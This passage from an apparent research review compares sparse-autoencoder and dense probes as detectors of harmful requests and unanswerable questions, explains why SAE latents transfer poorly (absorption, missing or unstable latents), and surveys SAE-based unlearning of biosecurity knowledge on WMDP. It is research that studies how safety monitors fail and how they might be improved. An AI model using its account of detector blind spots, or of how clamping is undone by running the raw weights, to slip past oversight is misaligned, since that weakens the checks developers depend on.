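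On SQuAD itself, the best latents at layer 31 were right about 80% of the time and the dense probes about 90%. On the other data, neither method was consistently better. The dense probe and several latents did well on the equations. A few latents matched the dense probe on IDK, but the latents did badly on BoolQ. On the celebrity questions, some latents did considerably better than chance, while the dense probe did badly. Both methods generally did worse at layer 20.

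On the celebrity questions, a latent worked on new data where a dense probe failed, which looks like what Smith's team had predicted. However, only a few of the top latents transferred this well, and a developer couldn't have known which ones without labelled celebrity questions. For SQuAD, the three latents that did best on the training data also tended to transfer best, but this did not hold generally. Combining up to five latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent elsewhere.

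Heindrich's team also searched for the best latent on each dataset separately and found one with more than 80% accuracy every time. These latents were often different from those found on SQuAD. The researchers suggest that special latents represent knowledge about celebrities. The latents that Ferrando and colleagues found for known and unknown entities would be obvious candidates. Since the model had suitable latents for each kind of question, the researchers blame the search method and see some promise in SAEs. But finding those latents took labelled examples of each kind of question, which a developer could also use to train a dense probe.

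Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD could make both methods considerably worse. BoolQ's unanswerable questions all come from mismatched passages, so a detector trained on them learns only one way a question can be unanswerable. Out-of-distribution accuracy varied strongly even among dense probes trained on different selections from SQuAD, so a comparison based on a single training run could favour either method by luck. Rewording the instructions that introduced each question had little effect on either method.

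### How dense probes cope with other shifts

Dense probes transferred almost perfectly in DeepMind's experiment, but this is not typical. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that probes trained to recognise true statements failed on negated ones. The probes may have learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which are also difficult for language models.

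Probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct can lose most of their predictive power on a new task. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that correct and incorrect answers were partly separable when the training and test data came from the same dataset. The separation weakened when the researchers left the test dataset out of training, and mostly disappeared when they trained on a different type of task. The drop was largest for long answers. But linear probes did well when the researchers trained and tested them on each dataset separately, so the activations still contained information about correctness, in directions that differed between datasets.

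Smaller changes in the data can do much less harm. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests a probe for binding errors, in which a model assigns a fact in its prompt to the wrong entity. The researchers fitted the probe once for each of six models, then compared it with the model's own confidence under three changes: unfamiliar names and obligations, new distracting text, and a different amount of interfering material. The probe did better than the model's confidence in all six models under each change, by an average of 0.100 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136). Each test changed only one aspect of the prompts, whereas a new application usually changes many at once.

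Re-expressing activations can improve transfer, as the DeepMind team had hoped, even without an SAE. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes anchored probes, which use how an activation relates to the activations of a fixed set of reference examples. When probes were trained on one set of maths problems (MATH) and tested on another (GSM8K), anchoring raised the AUROC from 0.630 to 0.753. It also improved every transfer between sets of trivia questions, by up to 0.131. It gave no advantage in a third group of tests, where the average was 0.779 with anchoring and 0.783 without.

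Distribution shifts on which dense probes fail would be a better test of sparse probes than DeepMind's harmful prompts, because sparse probes could outperform dense ones on those shifts.

An SAE may also help developers notice that a shift has occurred. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model only on clean children's stories and then gave it stories with spelling mistakes. With a mistake in every word, nearly 30% more latents became active. The researchers combine two signs of an unfamiliar input into one score:

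score = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of that data on which latent i was active. Each unit of activity adds about 6.9 to the score for a latent that was active on one example in a thousand, and nothing for a latent that was active on half the examples. A high score could warn a detector's operator that an input is unlike the training data, but it wouldn't show whether the detector was wrong.

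### Cases where SAEs did better

Some researchers have tried to improve SAEs by training them on a single subject. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions with their answers. At the same sparsity, these SAEs accounted for 15 to 20% more of the variation in the activations than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. They also had latents for specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis. Several of the Gemma Scope latents that the researchers list respond instead to ordinary words like "often".

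These results concern reconstruction and interpretability within medicine. O'Neill and colleagues did not test detectors on new data, so their study doesn't show that specialised SAEs transfer better. It does suggest that developers who know what kind of text their detector will process could train the SAE on similar text. When DeepMind tried this, fine-tuning on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe.

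In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) tested transfer more directly, using medical search. They trained SAEs on text embeddings and used the resulting codes to find documents relevant to a query. They tested three embedding models on six medical datasets, some similar to the training data and some not. Search on familiar data was better with the sparse codes than with the original embeddings. On unfamiliar data, performance fell less with the sparse codes, especially when the documents were very different from those in training.

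In this case, a sparse code did transfer better than a dense one. However, unlike an ordinary SAE, this one learned directly from information about the task, because its training rewarded codes that kept queries close to their relevant documents as well as accurate reconstruction. This extra training may explain the advantage as much as sparsity does. Ranking documents by relevance is also a different task from detecting a named concept.

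Heindrich and colleagues note that the SAE latents Bricken and colleagues used to detect prompts about biological weapons could also generalise well to other languages in specific settings. They describe this task as depending mostly on particular words, unlike answerability. But the French sentences in the "living room" test show that detection can fail in translation even when a concept is tied to particular words. Transfer therefore depends on whether the chosen latent responds to the same concept in both languages.

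The strongest claim for SAE detectors on new data comes from a vendor's report, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Rakuten, a Japanese online retail and technology company, wanted to detect personal information in text before its AI agents processed it further. The two companies trained detectors on synthetic data and tested them on real data. Goodfire reports that SAE probes generalised much better than other probes, and that they also did better on non-English text and noisy data.

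Rakuten faced this change of data in practice, which makes the result more relevant to real use than a test on shifts that researchers design. But Goodfire has a commercial interest in the success of the SAE-based tools it develops, and outsiders can't easily repeat a test on a company's customer data. The task may also suit SAEs unusually well, because names, addresses and phone numbers are easy to recognise wherever they appear and a few latents could plausibly cover them, whereas a request can be harmful without containing any telltale words.

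Goodfire also reports that the SAE probes cost 15 to 500 times less than using a language model to check each text, with comparable accuracy. Probes in general have this advantage, and a dense probe on the same activations would cost even less because it needs no SAE.

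## Why sparse autoencoders generalise poorly to new data

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would have one latent or a small group of latents for each. When the dense probe transferred better than the sparse ones, they listed four possible reasons. First, harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. Second, it may be such a combination, but the SAE's latents may represent the basic concepts imprecisely. Third, the SAE may lack latents for some of these concepts, so that a probe has to approximate the missing directions with other latents. Fourth, the SAE's latents for accidental cues may be as good as its latents for genuine signs of harmful intent, in which case training a sparse probe would not favour the genuine ones.

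The researchers guess that several of these explanations apply. Imprecise or missing latents would be a reason to train better SAEs. If even a perfect SAE failed to isolate harmful intent, the problem would be more basic, since people want detectors for concepts of this kind. Harmful intent might also be a vague concept that depends on the labellers' values, but that would make a dense probe's strong performance on new prompts surprising. If accidental cues are the cause, a person could remove the latents for those cues by hand, though the researchers had in effect already done this by cleaning the data.

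### Telling the explanations apart

The dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction lost accuracy almost only on the new prompts. Neither accidental cues nor a concept that is complicated for the model would stop an SAE from reconstructing activations faithfully, so the SAE must also have dropped or distorted something that mattered on those prompts.

Another test is to use labels from the new data to choose the latents. If a few latents chosen this way detect the concept well, the SAE has suitable latents and the difficulty is finding them with the training data. Heindrich and colleagues got this result with unanswerable questions. Every dataset had a good latent, but it often differed between datasets. Their result also fits the explanation that the concept isn't simple, because the model may have no single concept of answerability that covers all the datasets.

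If no small group of latents works even with labels from the new data, researchers can try a larger SAE or one trained on more relevant text. If that helps, the original latents were probably missing or imprecise. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data improved DeepMind's single latents, so the dictionary was part of the problem. The cause of the remaining gap is hard to identify without knowing which concepts the model uses.

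### Latents that stay inactive when their concept is present

A detector misses a harmful prompt if none of its latents activate on that prompt. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably latents respond to the texts they should respond to. They used a language model to write new texts with the same properties as those that activate a latent, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. The method doesn't use labels, so a bad label can't distort the result. Many latents that seemed easy to interpret had poor sensitivity, and human readers confirmed that the texts these latents missed resembled the originals. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew larger in all seven types tested.

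Researchers make this worse on new data by keeping the latents that are active on the positive training examples, because the gaps in those latents then tend to lie outside the training data. Suppose a latent responds to requests about weapons but not to requests about poisons. If all the harmful training prompts concern weapons, the latent looks perfect on the training data and researchers choose it as the detector, but it misses every new prompt about poisons. The latent for living rooms, which did well on English sentences and badly on French ones, is a measured example.

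Absorption is a more specific fault, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" by (0, 1), so the activation on "short" is (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the latent for "short" has the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, that latent alone can reconstruct the activation at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The latent for "starts with S" is then inactive on "short", although the activation still contains the concept. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, illustrates this with a latent that is active on 95% of the tokens that start with S and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

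First letters are convenient for measuring absorption because the correct answer is always known. *A is for Absorption* (2024) compares a linear probe for each of the 26 letters with the SAE latent most similar to it. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes. In SAEs with few latents active at a time, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words, while in those with many active latents they caught most words but had more false positives. The cleanest letter latents came from SAEs with about 25 to 50 active latents. Adjusting the SAE's settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

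The test also has to show that another latent has taken over the concept. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a case as full absorption only when all of a letter's main latents are practically zero and a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction.

Which words become exceptions depends on the SAE's training text, so a developer can't easily predict them. A k-sparse probe can make up for absorption by including the latents for the exceptions, but only if those exceptions occur in the probe's training examples. A dense probe can read the direction (1, 0) directly from the activation, so it doesn't need to learn the exceptions separately.

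### Missing concepts and unstable dictionaries

An SAE can leave out much of an activation even when its reported accuracy is almost perfect. In many models, a few extremely large values that depend little on the text cause most of the variation in the activations to lie along one direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. If the direction's share of the variation is w, the unexplained share of the remaining variation is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. In GPT-2, w is 0.97, so SAEs that leave 0.4% of the total variation unexplained leave about 13% of the remaining variation unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the total variation but miss 33% of the variation outside the main direction.

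This distortion is small in the original Gemma Scope SAEs, where the ratio is close to 1, so it probably doesn't explain DeepMind's result. In Gemma Scope 2, the median ratio is 2.1. The missing variation also doesn't have to consist of concepts that people can name.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose a rule for which concepts an SAE of limited size will lack. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions and prove, under some further conditions, that SAEs with suitable sparsity recover the most common concepts in their training data first and add rarer ones as their size increases. If this holds for language models, an SAE trained on general text could easily lack concepts that matter mainly in harmful requests. That would fit the improvement from fine-tuning on chat data.

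An SAE's latents also depend on its random initialisation. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of the latents in an SAE for Llama 3 8B had a match in a second SAE trained on the same data. The most important latents can be the least stable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures a latent's importance by how much worse the model predicts text when the latent is set to zero. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. The cause is again the dominant direction. Many different groups of latents can add up to it, and each training run arrives at a different group.

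Other evidence suggests that SAE latents are more stable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text embedding models. About 70% of the latents in the SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of data, 26 to 59% of latents matched. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, usually produced no matches and never more than 15%. Because the embeddings represent whole texts, these figures may not apply to SAEs trained on the residual stream.

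A sparse probe is more vulnerable to this instability than a dense one. A study by Gerasimov and colleagues, cited in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that individual latents often don't recur from one training run to the next, but the subspaces they span mostly do. A dense probe on the reconstruction could use the whole subspace, while a probe on five latents depends on how one run divided that subspace into latents.

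### How far newer designs help

Smith and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs encouraging because a fairly small change to the loss seemed to have substantially reduced both absorption and the tendency of latents to combine several concepts. They mentioned this only briefly and did not test whether the change improved their detectors. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, the newer ones were not significantly better for probing.

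*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* addresses unstable latents by removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The SAEs also reconstructed the rest of the activation better. But the accuracy of probes using 20 latents, averaged over four common text-classification tasks, changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Although those tasks didn't test transfer, the result shows that fixing a serious fault in an SAE may do little to improve detection.

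Making SAEs larger may reduce absorption. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predicted that a general latent that disappears as an SAE grows would return in an even larger one, alongside the specific latents that replaced it. They tested this on hierarchies of word prefixes, places and biological species. SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents recovered both general and specific concepts best, and in some cases the general latent did disappear and return.

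This seems to conflict with the finding that sensitivity falls as SAEs grow. Both could be true if larger SAEs represent more of the relevant concepts but also have many more latents that respond unreliably. A developer who moved to a larger SAE would then have better latents available but would also have to avoid more unreliable ones.

### An experiment with known concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied transfer with artificial data in which they knew every concept. They use z for the strengths of the true concepts, not for an SAE's code as above. The activation is

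y = Wz

where each column of W is the direction of one concept. There are more concepts than dimensions, and at most k concepts are active at once, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. The detector has to tell whether the first concept is stronger than 0.5.

The test data contain only concepts that appear in the training data, but in new combinations. Whenever the first concept is active in the training data, the other active concepts come from one half of the list, whereas in the test data they come from the other half.

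A small case shows how this can mislead a linear probe. Suppose three concepts have the directions (2, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the training data combine the first with the second and the second with the third. The probe

score = y₁ + 0.58y₂ − 1

then equals 2z₁ − z₃ − 1, apart from rounding. When the third concept is absent, the score is 2z₁ − 1, which is above zero exactly when the first concept is stronger than 0.5. When the first is absent, the score is always negative. The probe therefore makes no mistakes on the training data. But if a test example combines the first concept at 0.8 with the third at 0.9, the score is −0.3 and the probe wrongly answers no. The researchers' formula for this kind of setting gives an accuracy of 75% on the new combination.

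The information is still in the activation, which is (1.15, −0.78) in this example. If at most two concepts are active and no strength is negative, only the strengths 0.8, 0 and 0.9 can produce it. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation can therefore find these strengths even when the combination is new.

An SAE doesn't carry out such a search. Its encoder computes the code in one step, using weights it learned from the combinations in its training data. The alternative is to solve for the code h afresh on every input by minimising

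½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

FISTA is a fast algorithm for this. Leaving out a term that speeds it up, each step is

h ← S(h − ηWᵀ(Wh − y))

The inner brackets contain the current reconstruction error, and η sets the step size. The function S moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets small entries to exactly zero. FISTA starts with all entries at zero and typically repeats the step 100 to 300 times. A latent that becomes active early can later become inactive, so the algorithm can correct its mistakes. It needs only the dictionary W from training.

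### Replacing the encoder and the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues first tested what they call the oracle, which is FISTA run with the true dictionary. A researcher would never have that dictionary for a real model. They measured recovery by pairing each true concept with one entry of the code and averaging the correlations, so that 1 is perfect. With 50 to 10,000 concepts, the oracle's recovery was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations, and detectors built on its codes were about 97% accurate on new ones. New combinations are therefore not an obstacle when the dictionary is right.

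DL-FISTA learns its own dictionary without labels, alternating between solving for the codes with FISTA and adjusting the dictionary to fit them. With up to 500 concepts, its codes were about 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the activations at any size.

To test whether the SAE's encoder or its dictionary was the problem, the researchers kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with FISTA, starting either from zero or from the SAE's code. Neither version made much difference. Recovery stayed between roughly 0.15 and 0.4, while DL-FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95 with its own dictionary. Varying λ over a wide range brought only modest gains. Correcting the lengths of the SAE's directions didn't help either, so the directions themselves must have been wrong.

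TopK SAEs were an exception when there were few concepts. With 100 concepts, their dictionary was nearly as good as DL-FISTA's and allowed a recovery of about 0.87. In another experiment with 100 concepts, scores for the codes from a TopK SAE's own encoder stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. The encoder may therefore be the weaker part of a TopK SAE when there are few concepts. With 5,000 concepts, ten of them active, a TopK SAE activated about the right number of latents, but only 3% of those latents matched concepts that were present.

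The swap tests suggest that the SAE's poor transfer is mostly due to its dictionary, rather than to its fixed encoder, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame in their introduction. The encoder may still contribute, however. In a version with three concepts, the researchers gave the SAE a more powerful encoder. The SAE then reconstructed familiar combinations almost perfectly, but still treated the new combination as though it were one of the familiar ones.

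DL-FISTA doesn't solve the problem at realistic sizes. Its recovery fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts, and it did worse than the linear probe. But it did about equally badly on familiar and new combinations, while the SAEs did worse on new ones. A language model probably represents far more than 10,000 concepts, so on this account the main unsolved problem is learning a good dictionary.

The experiment supports two of DeepMind's four explanations, that latents are imprecise and that some are missing. It can't test whether harmful intent is complicated for a real model, because the researchers made the detector's target a single concept.

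### Results on real activations

The researchers then compared the same methods on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They fitted a logistic regression to each method's codes on eight text-classification datasets, including professions, product reviews and news topics.

| Average accuracy | Linear probe on the activations | SAE | DL-FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
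| Gemma 2 2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

In Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the linear probe was only about 0.2 points in both models. It also took 200 steps of FISTA for each activation, while the SAE needs a single pass and the linear probe needs no sparse code. The SAE for Pythia was trained on 50,000 tokens, far fewer than the billions used for large published SAEs, so it may not represent SAEs well.

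The test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, so the results don't show that DL-FISTA transfers better than an SAE or a probe. They do show that it can run on a real model with a dictionary of 16,384 directions.

### How many dimensions linear detection needs

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that linear probes should struggle. Their argument relies on *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), which distinguishes between representing concepts linearly and reading them linearly. In both cases the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions. The question is how many dimensions the activation needs for someone to recover the strengths of all d concepts when up to k are active.

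With a non-linear method such as minimising the L1 norm, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(d/k) is enough. If every concept must have its own linear probe, the required number is at least proportional to (k²/log k) log(d/k). Linear probes need more dimensions because each one picks up a little interference from every other active concept, and these errors can add up.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues take a million concepts with 100 active at once. The natural logarithm of 1,000,000/100 is about 9.21, and that of 100 is about 4.61, so the two formulas give

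100 × 9.21 ≈ 920

(100²/4.61) × 9.21 ≈ 20,000

A typical language model's residual stream has about 4,096 dimensions. They conclude that this is enough to store these concepts but far too few for linear probes to read them.

The formulas show only how the requirement grows, and each contains an unknown constant that this calculation sets to one. In the researchers' simulations, the constant for non-linear recovery was about 2, which doubles the first number to roughly 1,840, still below 4,096. For linear probes, a constant of 0.2 would reduce the second number to about 4,000, and the conclusion would no longer hold.

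Another problem with the second number is that the proof behind it doesn't cover 100 active concepts out of a million. Garg and colleagues prove their lower limit only when the permitted error is greater than √5 × k^1.5/√d, which is about 2.2 in this example. An error that large would make the task trivial, because the strengths lie between −1 and 1 and a probe that always answers zero is never off by more than 1. If the permitted error is 0.5, the proof covers at most 36 active concepts, for which the formula for the lower limit gives about 3,700 dimensions.

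### Why linear probes can still work

The claim that linear probes fail on new combinations uses a stricter standard than DeepMind's test, in which a linear probe was almost perfect on new prompts. This explains much of the apparent conflict between them. The theorem by Garg and colleagues is about reading every concept in every possible combination. Detecting harmful intent takes only one probe, which has to work on the prompts people actually write. A model can represent one important concept along a direction with little interference, even if it can't do so for a million concepts.

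The simulations show the same difference. With many concepts, the linear probes' average recovery fell to 0.07 because most concepts had become unreadable. But the probe for the first concept still separated strong from weak cases on new combinations, with an AUROC of about 0.93.

The artificial task is also unusually hard. In the test data the first concept is always active, and the detector has to distinguish a strength of 0.51 from one of 0.49. In practice, a detector more often has to tell whether a concept is clearly present or absent. The probe in the three-concept example scores 2z₁ − z₃ − 1. If the first concept is either fully present or absent, the score is at least 0 when it is present and at most −1 when it is absent, whatever the third concept does, so the probe that was right on 75% of the new combinations would separate these two groups perfectly.

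The model may also make the task easier. A chat model has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them, so by a middle layer it may already have combined many signs of harm into one clear direction. The dense probe would only have to find that direction, whereas an SAE could still split it among several imprecise latents.

Linear probes can also fail to transfer, as some did on questions about invented celebrities. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' theory concerns combinations of concepts that are missing from the training data, but they point out that no public benchmark holds back known combinations in natural text. A developer could build a small benchmark for harmful intent by putting direct requests about poisons and role-play requests about weapons in the training set, and role-play requests about poisons in the test set.

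## Removing knowledge from a language model

A detector can stop a model from answering harmful requests, but the model still has the knowledge it would have used. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge. If a few SAE latents represent a dangerous subject, suppressing them could remove the subject and might leave the model's other knowledge intact. In an early test from October 2024, SAEs damaged unrelated knowledge more than an existing fine-tuning method did. Several later SAE-based methods have reportedly done better than that fine-tuning method, but some of them only filter how the model uses its knowledge and don't remove it.

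### What successful unlearning requires

After successful unlearning, a model no longer has the target knowledge, keeps its other knowledge and abilities, and can't easily be made to regain what was removed. Meeting only one of these conditions is easy. For example, a model that outputs random letters reveals nothing dangerous but is useless, and one that merely declines to discuss a subject may discuss it when someone rewords the question.

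Ideally, a model with some knowledge removed would match one trained from scratch without the texts that contain that knowledge. As Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, retraining a large model costs too much, so researchers usually have no such model to compare with. Most rely on test questions instead.

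### The WMDP questions and the RMU method

The most common test uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes it as a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, each with four answers, that serves as a proxy measure of a model's harmful knowledge. The biology part, WMDP-bio, has 1,273 questions on subjects such as genetics and virology. For both biology and cybersecurity, the benchmark also supplies texts to use in the unlearning itself, with a "forget" collection about the dangerous subject and a "retain" collection of related but harmless texts.

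The makers of WMDP also introduced a fine-tuning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which has become the usual rival for SAE-based methods. RMU trains the weights in a few layers to lower this loss:

L = ‖h(f) − cu‖² + α‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖²

Here h(f) is the model's activation on a forget text, u is a fixed random direction and c is a large number. The first term pushes activations on forget texts towards cu, a meaningless point. The second term keeps the changed model's activation on a harmless text, h(r), close to the original model's, h₀(r), so that the model handles harmless texts as it did before. Suppose the original activation on a forget text is (3, 1), u is (0, 1) and c is 200. Training then pushes the activation towards (0, 200), far from anything the later layers normally receive.

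### Which questions the model really knows

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested whether SAEs could remove knowledge from a language model in a way that people can inspect. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2B and its successor, Gemma 2 2B.

The older model answered 560 of the 1,273 biology questions (44%) correctly, but some of these answers must have been guesses. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 44% therefore corresponds to answering about 25% of the questions without guessing.

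To find questions whose answers the model knew, the researchers asked each one with its four answers in all 24 possible orders. They kept only the 172 questions (13.5% of the total) that the older model got right every time. They applied the same filter to the questions for measuring side effects, which came from MMLU and covered US history, geography, computer science and human ageing.

Even this strict filter doesn't guarantee that the model knows the biology. The longest answer is the right one in 42% of WMDP-bio questions, and answers like "All of the above" are usually right. On 39 of the 172 questions, the older model chose the right answer in all 24 orders of the options when the prompt left out the question, so its answers there didn't depend on biological knowledge that unlearning could remove.

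### Choosing and clamping the latents

The researchers selected latents by how often they were active on the WMDP forget texts and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded every latent active on more than a set share of the Wikipedia tokens, such as 1%, and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the forget texts. With a 1% threshold, they would discard a latent active on 30% of forget tokens and 5% of Wikipedia tokens, but keep one active on 4% of forget tokens and 0.1% of Wikipedia tokens.

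They then clamped each chosen latent to a negative value wherever it was active. Multiplying the latent's activation by a negative number instead removed about as much knowledge but had more side effects, especially when done to several latents at once.

Latent 9163, from the middle of the older model, illustrates the effect of clamping. It is active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. The researchers tested it on a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats that live near people. The right answer refers to selective pressure from human activity.

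| Clamped value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: more than 99% probability on the right answer |
| 0 to −5 | Very little |
| −10 to −15 | Probability moves from the right answer to one wrong answer |
| About −20 | More than 99% probability on that wrong answer |

The model predicted ordinary web text almost as well as before at clamp values down to −20, and its answers to the unrelated MMLU questions got worse only below −30. When the researchers clamped randomly chosen latents that were active on the same prompt, some had no effect and others caused large side effects. Clamping removed a significant amount of knowledge with little damage only when the latents were related to biology.

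Switching the latent off did not change the answer, so the model did not need the latent to answer the question. The same information may have been present in other latents or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The answer changed only when the researchers pushed the activation well past the point where the concept is absent. On a token with the latent's highest recorded value, 10.88, clamping the latent to 0 moves the activation by 10.88 units along the latent's direction, and clamping it to −20 moves it by 30.88 units.

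### Whether a confident wrong answer is forgetting

A model that knew nothing about the bats would be right in about 6 of the 24 orders, whether it guessed or always chose the same letter. Farrell and colleagues therefore expect a perfectly unlearned model to get at most 6 right. With latent 9163 clamped, the model met this standard, getting 5 orders right and 19 wrong. With other latents and questions, it got between 2 and 24 orders wrong.

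But the model assigned a probability of more than 99% to a wrong answer, whereas a model that has forgotten something should be uncertain. Farrell and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. An intervention may destroy the knowledge, so the model guesses, or replace it with something else, so the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. They leave open which is easier to achieve and which is more desirable.

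A consistently wrong model can still reveal information. Anyone who knew about the alteration could rule out the answer the model gives most often, which would raise their chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three. Wrong answers may still hinder someone who wants to cause harm and doesn't know about the alteration. But they also mislead people with harmless questions about evolution, for whom "I don't know" would be a better answer.

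RMU doesn't make a model behave as if it had never learned the material either. After RMU, the older Gemma model chose answer A on 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before. A model that always chose A would score about 25%, the same as one that guessed, so an accuracy near 25% doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or has lost the ability to use the answer options.

### The comparison with RMU

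To remove more than one topic, Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at once in the newer Gemma model, using a ready-made Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3. They compared the results with RMU at many settings. Both methods could lower the WMDP-bio score by similar amounts, but clamping did more damage to the answers to unrelated questions. On ordinary web text, however, clamping worsened the model's predictions less than RMU did.

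Clamping adds little loss on web text partly because the researchers excluded latents that are often active on general text, so clamping seldom changes anything there. This result is therefore weak evidence of how clamping affects exam questions, where the latents may be active more often. In a second selection method, the researchers measured each latent's influence on the right answer, then dropped latents that also harmed performance on unrelated questions. This step was meant to filter out latents related to the multiple-choice format. On the older model, this method had slightly fewer side effects.

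Clamping might also work simply because the SAE detects dangerous questions and any large push at that moment confuses the model, even one unrelated to biology. To test this, the researchers kept the original latents as the trigger but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen ones. In the newer model, the random directions produced much less unlearning and added more loss, so the specific directions mattered. In the older model, random directions worked as well as the real ones, which weakens the interpretation of latent 9163, since it comes from that model.

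The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening would need to change a great deal before this approach could succeed. They also suggested comparing it with steering along a direction computed from biology and non-biology prompts. Computing that direction requires only labelled texts, which clamping already uses to find its latents, so the comparison would show whether the SAE is needed.

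### How the experiment became a standard test

*SAEBench* turns this experiment into a score for comparing SAEs. It selects latents in the same way, clamps them in Gemma 2 2B, and repeats this with many combinations of three settings. It then discards every run whose accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions is 0.99 or lower, and reports the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the remaining runs. For example, if there were 300 MMLU questions and the original model had answered them all correctly, a run with more than two mistakes would be discarded.

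The threshold sets the same limit on side effects for every SAE, so SAEs can be compared by how much they unlearn. Later papers on SAE design use the threshold this way. *AbsTopK* (2025), for example, reports one minus the accuracy, so a higher number means more unlearning.

The score has several limits as a measure of unlearning. It is the best result from many runs, so someone removing knowledge from a real model would need to confirm it on new questions. It measures side effects only on subjects far from biology, although damage is most likely in harmless biology. It also ranks SAEs against each other, so a new design can rank first and still do worse than RMU. *SAEBench* uses only WMDP-bio because Gemma 2 2B performed too poorly on most of the other unlearning datasets to test whether knowledge had been removed.

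### Clamping that depends on the context

The simplest way to reduce side effects is to clamp less often. *Don't Forget It!* proposes a modified clamping procedure and reports that it retains safe knowledge better than both RMU and the original procedure.

*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) introduces Dynamic SAE Guardrails, which also clamp latents while the model runs, but whether they do so depends on the context. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the guardrails produced more unlearning than the other methods tested and kept MMLU scores high. The paper also measures conversation quality with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates the model's replies over two turns.

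In that comparison, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was still 88% after RMU. This is presumably a share of the questions that the model had known before unlearning. It can't be a share of the full set, because small models answer well under half of those questions correctly even before unlearning. The paper suggests that RMU did badly because the cybersecurity forget collection is small. But other researchers got much better results from RMU on the same subject, so part of the guardrails' lead may come from how RMU was set up in this comparison.

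### Using latents to guide changes to the weights

Clamping does not change the model's weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without clamping. Three groups have therefore used SAE latents to guide fine-tuning instead. The fine-tuned model runs without the SAE.

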